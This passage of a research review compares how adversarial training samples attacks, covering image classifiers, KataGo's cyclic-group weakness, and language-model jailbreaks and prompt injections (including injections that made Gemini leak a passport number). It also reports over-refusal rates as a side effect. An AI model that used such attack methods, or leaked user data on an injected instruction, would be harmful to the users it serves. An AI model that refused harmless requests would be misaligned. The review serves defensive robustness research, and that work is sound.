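|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack | 6.1 | 42.0 | 63.5 |
| MAX | 12.5 | 49.0 | 65.7 |
| Adaptive sampler | 14.4 | 51.1 | 62.5 |
| Newest attack, with penalty | 21.4 | 70.9 | 68.6 |
| Adaptive sampler, with penalty | 15.4 | 63.3 | 72.2 |

The adaptive sampler has no consistent advantage. Without the penalty, it does best in the first two columns and worst in the third. With the penalty, it does worse than training on the newest attack in the first two columns and better in the third. The penalty helps in every comparison, by 1 to 29 points, though part of this gain comes from the better starting model. Dai and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on known attacks chosen at random, so the effect of adapting the probabilities remains unknown.

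Adding an attack to training also made the model more vulnerable to one it hadn't trained on. The model without the penalty scored 28.4% under ℓ∞ attacks before fine-tuning on warping, and between 6.1% and 14.4% afterwards, depending on the rule.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues replaced the worst-case search in the penalty with random noise, which doesn't depend on the model. After initial training on ℓ2 attacks, average accuracy over 12 attacks was 44.3% with no penalty, 48.9% with the worst-case penalty and 49.2% with uniform noise. At this stage, random changes protected against unseen attacks as well as changes chosen to exploit the current model's weaknesses. However, the noise lowered accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by about three points, and it often did harm when used during fine-tuning.

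### Matching attacks to classes

Khamaiseh, Jost and colleagues (2025), in *Powerful & Generalizable, Why not both?*, report better protection against unseen attacks with a method called Various Attacks. Before training, the program measures how much each attack raises the loss on each class of image. It assigns the most vulnerable class the attack that raises its loss most, removes that attack from the list, and repeats this for the next class. Training then runs in phases, with stronger attacks in later phases. Each phase applies every attack to every class in turn and ends with the assigned pairs.

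Since the program fixes the assignments before training starts, the method is a curriculum, not adaptive sampling. The match between attacks and classes may be weak, because the program picks one attack for each batch based on the batch's "average" class. An ordinary batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images contains about 13 from each class, so around 90% of the images would get an attack chosen for a different class.

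The results are good. Under AutoAttack, the method scored 55.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.0% for LAS-AT, the learned attack strategy, and 48.3% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 it scored 25.9%, one point above standard training. However, none of the test attacks was of an unseen type:

- All of them used the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.
- Two of them, Carlini–Wagner and a version of PGD with momentum, were also used in training.
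- Khamaiseh and colleagues selected the training attacks partly by their effect on accuracy under FGSM and PGD, so those two influenced the tuning.

AutoAttack searches the same set of changes in a new way. Accuracy was 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under 40-step PGD. The gap was 3 points for standard training and 16 for GAIRAT, so gradient masking may explain some of the high PGD score.

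The experiments compared the method only with other published defences, several of which use a single attack type. They didn't equalise compute or include a version that assigned the same attacks to classes at random. The method may well improve robustness within its threat model, but the gain could come from using several attacks, the order of the phases or the class assignments.

### Newly trained opponents in Go

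In tests on Go, the attacker is another player that can learn from the defended program's mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the cyclic attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which it fails to protect until it is too late. The attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it, and one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

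KataGo learns by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. Search is measured in visits, and about 64 per move are enough for superhuman play. The original attacker won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo that used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two forms of adversarial training in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which starts a small share of self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a per cent) from positions typical of the cyclic attack.

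Tseng and colleagues designed the second, which adapts to KataGo's current weaknesses. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against that attacker stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo before the next round.

Both defences worked against the attackers they had trained on. In the nine-round version, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker at 256 visits. To test the finished programs, Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its parameters or compute its gradients.

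| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set positions, December 2023 | New non-cyclic attack | 512 | 91% |
| Set positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Set positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
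| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The non-cyclic attack tricks KataGo into giving away two stones that it then can't recapture under the rules. Training this attacker took 6% as much compute as training the KataGo version it beat. The separately trained attacker in the last two rows took less than 5%, and the final attacker in the series took 26%.

The nine rounds provided some protection, since the separately trained attacker almost never won at 4,096 visits. But the attacks that succeeded were hardly new. Every attacker in the series used a cyclic group, as did the separately trained one, which started from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. People find the differences between these attacks slight and can easily defend against all of them, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

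KataGo's vulnerability to cyclic attacks doesn't seem to come from its convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, and it lost 78% of games to a cyclic attacker at 65,536 visits.

They identify a lack of diversity in training as one of the main problems. Each attacker in the series started from the previous one, so the nine rounds produced variations on the same idea. Adapting to the latest attacker may have narrowed the training, but the study has no control to test this. A suitable control would train KataGo with the same compute against a random mixture of independently trained attackers. Adding attackers would take a lot of compute, since training the existing ones took 18 times as much as training the defence.

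### Variety or adaptivity?

The table shows how far each study meets the conditions for a fair test of adaptive sampling.

| Study | Unseen attack types in the test | Uniform-sampling control at equal compute | Attacks on the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Yes, but mostly inside the training region | No sampler to test | Yes |
| *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* | Yes | No sampler to test | Yes |
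| Dai and colleagues, continual training | Yes, until training adds them | No | Yes |
| Khamaiseh and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Tseng and colleagues | One; the others were new cyclic attacks | No | Yes, by training new opponents |

None of these studies isolates the effect of adaptive sampling. In the experiment that comes closest, a fine-tuning experiment by Dai and colleagues, the adaptive sampler sometimes did better and sometimes did worse than simpler rules against unseen attacks.

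The evidence for variety in training is stronger but mixed. PAT's results suggest that a wider training region helps when it covers the new attack. Adding attack types is less reliable. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to ℓ2 training gave almost no further benefit, and fine-tuning on warping made a model more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. The harm was milder in Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, where adding a group of attacks slightly lowered accuracy on a group not yet used in training.

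Croce and Hein have already trained versions of E-AT with adaptive and with equal probabilities, using the same two attacks and the same number of epochs. Evaluating both versions on fog, snow and warping would directly test whether adapting the probabilities helps against attacks that neither version has trained on.

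## How are attack prompts sampled when language models are trained to resist them?

Developers mostly train language models on attacks made for the current version of the model, and they often keep only the attacks that succeed. The resulting models resist these attacks and many similar ones, but the protection weakens as attacks become less like those in training. In one fairly close comparison, training on fresh attacks worked better than training on a fixed set. It is unknown how much the choice among stored attacks matters, because the studies that choose them by performance lack a control that samples them uniformly.

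The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as fiction. A prompt injection hides an attacker's instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's.

Adversarial training is slower for text than for images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. A program has to try many replacements and check the results. According to *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, a leading search method called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) needed 20 minutes to build one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. Developers therefore tend to store and reuse attacks.

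A language model can also resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, so attack success rates mean little unless researchers measure how often it refuses harmless requests.

### A pool of past attacks

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used a sampler that chooses from a growing pool of attacks to train classifiers built from language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained the classifiers on tasks such as spotting spam and deciding which of two chatbot conversations was less harmful. Accuracy on unaltered text usually held steady or improved, which is the nearest measure of side effects because classifiers don't refuse requests.

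Each round of training has three steps:

1. The program uses GCG to build 200 new attacks on the current model and adds them to the pool.
2. It takes up to 800 attacks from the pool and adds unaltered examples until it has 1,000 items.
3. It trains the model on these items and saves a copy.

The first round therefore uses 200 attacks and 800 unaltered examples, and the fourth uses 800 attacks and 200 unaltered examples. The program trains on every attack in the pool until the pool holds more than 800, after which it has to select which attacks to use.

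It ranks the attacks by loss and by recency, with the highest ranks for the highest losses and the newest attacks. It then averages the two ranks and draws each attack with a weight of

exp(0.005 × average rank)

An attack ranked 140 places above another has about twice its weight (exp(0.7) ≈ 2), and one ranked 1,000 places above has about 148 times the weight (exp(5) ≈ 148). The table shows four invented attacks from a pool of 2,000, which is the pool's size after ten rounds.

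| Attack | Loss rank | Recency rank | Average rank | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, high loss | 1,900 | 1,950 | 1,925 | 4,900 |
| New, low loss | 400 | 1,950 | 1,175 | 116 |
| Old, high loss | 1,900 | 150 | 1,025 | 55 |
| Old, low loss | 300 | 150 | 225 | 1 |

Prioritized Level Replay, the method for choosing game levels, also combines ranks with ages, but it gives extra weight to levels it hasn't used recently. Howe and colleagues' sampler favours the newest attacks, so old attacks with low losses practically disappear from training as the pool grows. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds, which produces a pool of 12,000 attacks. In a pool that size, an attack ranked 3,000 places below another has less than a three-millionth of its weight. Models could then lose their resistance to old attacks, just as models trained with the image curriculum lost their resistance to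 weaker ones.

The attacks also get stronger on a fixed schedule. GCG runs for about 8 search steps at the start of training and 64 at the end, because an attack of constant strength would hardly ever succeed against the later models.

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. The weights can explain little of the early drop, since the program used every stored attack for the first four rounds. The largest models trained for only five rounds, so the weights could affect only their last round. Howe and colleagues report no comparison with uniform sampling, which they could have made by replacing 0.005 with zero to give every attack in the pool the same weight.

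### How far the protection carries

Howe and colleagues ran several tests on the trained classifiers, ranging from a longer run of the training attack to a new threat model. In training, the attack text always came at the end of the prompt.

| What changed | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search effort | GCG with 128 steps instead of at most 64 | Models of all sizes became more robust, at similar rates |
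| Search method | A search that uses no gradients | Models of all sizes became much more robust |
| Position | Attack text 90% of the way through the prompt | Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| Position | Attack text at the start of the prompt | No model was reliably protected |

The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the search without gradients is a weaker attack than GCG. Training on a weak attack gave less protection against a strong one. When Howe and colleagues trained models on random strings and tested them with GCG, the attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and large models benefited less.

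In the last two rows, the attacker may put text in a place that was off limits during training, which changes the threat model. The failures may have happened because the models partly learned to discount the end of the prompt, which doesn't help when the attack is somewhere else. The test with text at the start of the prompt used only one random seed, but the failure appeared on several tasks.

Attackers also gained more from extra compute than developers did. When a developer doubled the compute used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate with less than twice their previous compute. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so large enough models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, but none of the models in the study had reached that point.

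### Attacks that evolve during training

The training method in *HarmBench* also keeps a pool of attacks, but it updates the 180 stored attacks instead of adding to them. At each training step, it draws eight of them uniformly, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 training steps, it replaces a fifth of the pool with fresh starting points to keep the attacks varied.

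Over the 500 training steps, each place in the pool is sampled about 22 times on average and receives about 110 search steps. Building 4,000 attacks from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would take more than 1,300 hours on one graphics card. The full training run took 16 hours on eight cards, or 128 card-hours.

The program minimises the sum of three losses. Two of them are

away loss = −log(1 − P(harmful opening))

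toward loss = −log P(refusal)

where P is the probability the model gives to a particular piece of text after reading the attack. If the model gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.9, the away loss is 2.3. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 0.1. The third loss comes from ordinary helpful conversations, which give the model a reason not to refuse everything.

GCG succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. Because these are different models, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Compared with a similar model that had no adversarial training, the trained model was more robust to every attack tested, including those not used in training. But the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model writes and revises the prompt.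 *HarmBench* suggests that training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

The evidence on side effects is limited. The trained model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, while a comparable model scored 6.5. MT-Bench doesn't directly measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is the behaviour this training is most likely to affect.

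### Keeping the attacks that succeed

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained its Gemini 2.5 model to ignore instructions hidden in emails and other data. The procedure resembles the bootstrapping of early face detectors, which collected a model's mistakes and added them to its training set:

1. The team generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools, such as one that retrieves email, and has access to private information.
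2. Three automated search methods looked for injections that made the model leak this information. Another program used their results as a starting point for many thousands more, and the team kept those that succeeded.
3. For each successful attack, the team produced a safe response by adding a warning to the prompt. They kept only responses that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked.

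The third step matters for harmless requests because the model learns to summarise an email despite the attack hidden in it. A model that learned only to refuse would be useless to anyone with a malicious email in their inbox.

The team trained and tested the models on separate sets of tools, conversations and private data. For example, training included attacks through email but none through calendar events. However, all three search methods contributed to the training data, so the tests did not involve a new type of search. The table shows how often (in %) new attacks, built separately for each model, obtained a passport number.

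| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which searches natural language | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor Critic, which searches natural language | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search, which searches random tokens | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, but TAP still nearly always succeeded through the calendar. Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways, so adversarial training may not explain the whole drop. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5 is easier to attack in natural language because it is more capable, since a model that follows instructions well can also follow an attacker's instructions.

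Results looked much better on old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with attacks built for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though these prompts used five tools absent from adversarial training. Defences that withstand a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

Adding a warning to the prompt at test time reduced TAP's success rate through the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so it accounts for most of this protection. But the warning is an instruction not to reveal private information, which could interfere when a user wants to share some.

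Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392, similar to the scores of other top models, on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbot answers. The leaderboard doesn't measure how often a model wrongly ignores legitimate instructions in an email or document.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for an agent that reads web pages and acts in the user's browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. Before the attacker commits to an attack, it can test drafts in a simulator, which returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

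OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker and prioritizes attacks on which the agent currently fails, which is a form of hard-example mining. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, and by December 2025 all users had an agent trained against recently discovered attacks. But OpenAI didn't report success rates, results on held-out attacks or how often the agent refused harmless tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

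### Self-play between attacker and defender

In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, the attacker and defender are the same model in two roles, so both improve together. Each round of their game works as follows:

1. The program gives the attacker a plain request from a fixed list of 26,000, half of them harmful and half harmless.
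2. The attacker rewrites the request. It tries to disguise a harmful request and to make a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
5. The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite, plus a bonus if the rewritten request is still as harmful or harmless as the original.

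The list of requests stays fixed, so the adaptation comes from how the attacker rewrites them. Harmless requests are essential, because without them a defender that refused everything would do very well.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of the game where a refusal always earns zero, no prompt leads to a negative reward for the defender at equilibrium. The defender can secure an expected reward of zero by refusing everything, so its expected reward at equilibrium must be at least zero. If any prompt still led to a negative reward, the attacker could use it every time and push the expected reward below zero. The guarantee covers untried prompts, much like PAIRED's guarantee for unseen mazes. But training may never reach the equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge classifies the answer as safe.

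The most useful experiment compares self-play to reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. Both methods also trained the model on ordinary helpful answers to preserve its general ability. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, in per cent.

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
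| Attack success, DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6 | 96.9 | 96.3 |

Self-play did clearly better on the first two tests and about the same on the third. Liu and colleagues measured almost equal total training times on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 3 hours 32 minutes for self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes for fixed attacks. This is good evidence that attacks written for the current model are more useful than old ones. It doesn't show whether a sampler should favour the hardest attacks, since neither version was designed to test that.

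Self-play also helped against three automated attack methods that were not part of training. On the 14-billion-parameter model, their success rates fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, from 17.0% to 10.5% and from 76% to 66%. The last method, which had the smallest relative drop, plans an attack over several turns of conversation, while the game in training had only one turn. These figures compare self-play with the original model, so they don't show whether training on fixed attacks would have worked as well.

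After self-play, the 14-billion-parameter model refused 3.1% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 0.8%, and the Llama model refused 6.4%, up from 1.6%. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step from the game, the Llama model answered only 53% of these requests, so a fairly small change to the training method can make a model much less useful.

Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender eventually used one tactic in 86% of its attempts, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. An attacker can keep exploiting the same weakness in a fixed defender, but has to find others when the defender learns. Retraining the defender does not always lead to variety, though. In the Go experiments, nine rounds of retraining produced only variations on the same attack.

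### Variety instead of difficulty

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that existing training lacks variety. They use latent adversarial training, which avoids the slow search over words by changing the model's internal activations instead of its prompt. The method finds a change that makes the model comply with a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite it. Earlier versions usually steer the model towards one fixed harmful answer, so it repeatedly trains against much the same failure.

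The new method learns 512 directions at once. For direction vₖ, the program changes the activations h in an early layer to

h′ = h + λvₖ

and measures the average shift cₖ that this causes in a later layer. It then adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c₅₁₂]. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how far its columns extend in different directions. For given lengths, it is largest when all the shifts are at right angles to each other. If two shifts each have length 1, the norm is 2 when they are at right angles and only 1.41 when they are identical. The program therefore looks for changes that have large effects and differ from one another.

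Training used plain harmful requests and needed no jailbreak prompts, so all seven attack methods in the test were new to the model. The table compares the method with an earlier one that aims at a single harmful answer. Harmfulness is averaged over the seven attacks on a scale from 0 to 100, where a high score means the model gave convincing and specific help. Refusals are the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

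| Model | Harmfulness: original | One target | Many directions | Refusals: original | One target | Many directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 38.4 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

The new method did better than the earlier one on both measures for all three models. Its biggest advantage was against an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks, where Qwen scored 6.3 with the new method and 19.9 with the earlier one. However, the new method roughly doubled refusals, or more, compared with the original models. The true increase could be larger, because training included 1,000 other prompts from the benchmark that supplied the refusal test.

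Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen on only the 64 most dissimilar directions. The model became as robust as with all 512, and more robust than with a single direction aimed at a fixed answer. They conclude that robustness depends on the range of behaviour, not the number of directions.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because it did not test 64 directions chosen at random or the 64 that cause the most harmful answers. If random directions worked just as well, 64 directions of any kind might be enough. If the most harmful ones worked better, difficulty would matter. The experiment still shows that a small, varied set can replace a much larger one, which would be useful to a developer who has to pay for each attack.

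### Consistency training

Consistency training is another approach to jailbreaks. It relies on the fact that a safety-trained model usually refuses a harmful request when it is stated plainly. The standard form records the model's answer to the plain request and trains the model to give the same answer when the request is disguised.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that fixed answers encourage the model to memorise their wording. In their version, the student model writes its own answer to the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the plain request and scores each token of the student's answer. For token yₜ, the score is

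δₜ = log P_student(yₜ | disguised request) − log P_teacher(yₜ | plain request)

where both probabilities also depend on the tokens so far. Suppose the student begins with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 0.6, while the teacher gives it 0.01. The score is then log(60), or about 4.1, and training makes that opening less likely. If the student begins with "Sorry" at a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is −2.2 and training makes it more likely.

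The program uses a fixed set of attack prompts and doesn't favour the difficult ones. Only the student's answers adapt, so the training always addresses the current model's mistakes.

Han and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful requests and their disguised versions. For each finished model, they used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker, which could revise its prompt several times after seeing the model's answers. The table shows the percentage of 83 held-out requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

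| Model | Original | Fixed answers | Student's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These success rates are very low for an attacker that trained against the finished model, but only the requests were new. The attacker relied on role play and invented scenarios, the same general style as the training attacks, and its first examples came from the training set. The results don't show how the models would handle an entirely different kind of attack.

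The study reports that gpt-oss-20b made considerably more unnecessary refusals after training on fixed answers, despite its perfect score in the table. This training also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 90.6% to 6.8%. Accuracy was 88.4% after training on the student's own answers.

At least one model lost more ability than the "minimal" amount in the title. With the new method, Qwen3-8B's maths accuracy fell from 80.8% to 59.2%, almost as much as with fixed answers, and its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 57.1% to 37.9%.

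The new method also used far more compute. Training the three models took about 16 hours, compared with roughly 20 minutes for fixed answers, partly because each student kept generating new answers. Qwen3-4B made 18 passes through its training prompts and generated eight answers per prompt on each pass, for a total of 144 per prompt. The fixed-answer version used one answer per prompt and made five passes. Some of the extra robustness may therefore come from longer training on more varied answers, although longer training on fixed answers might have damaged the models' other abilities even more.
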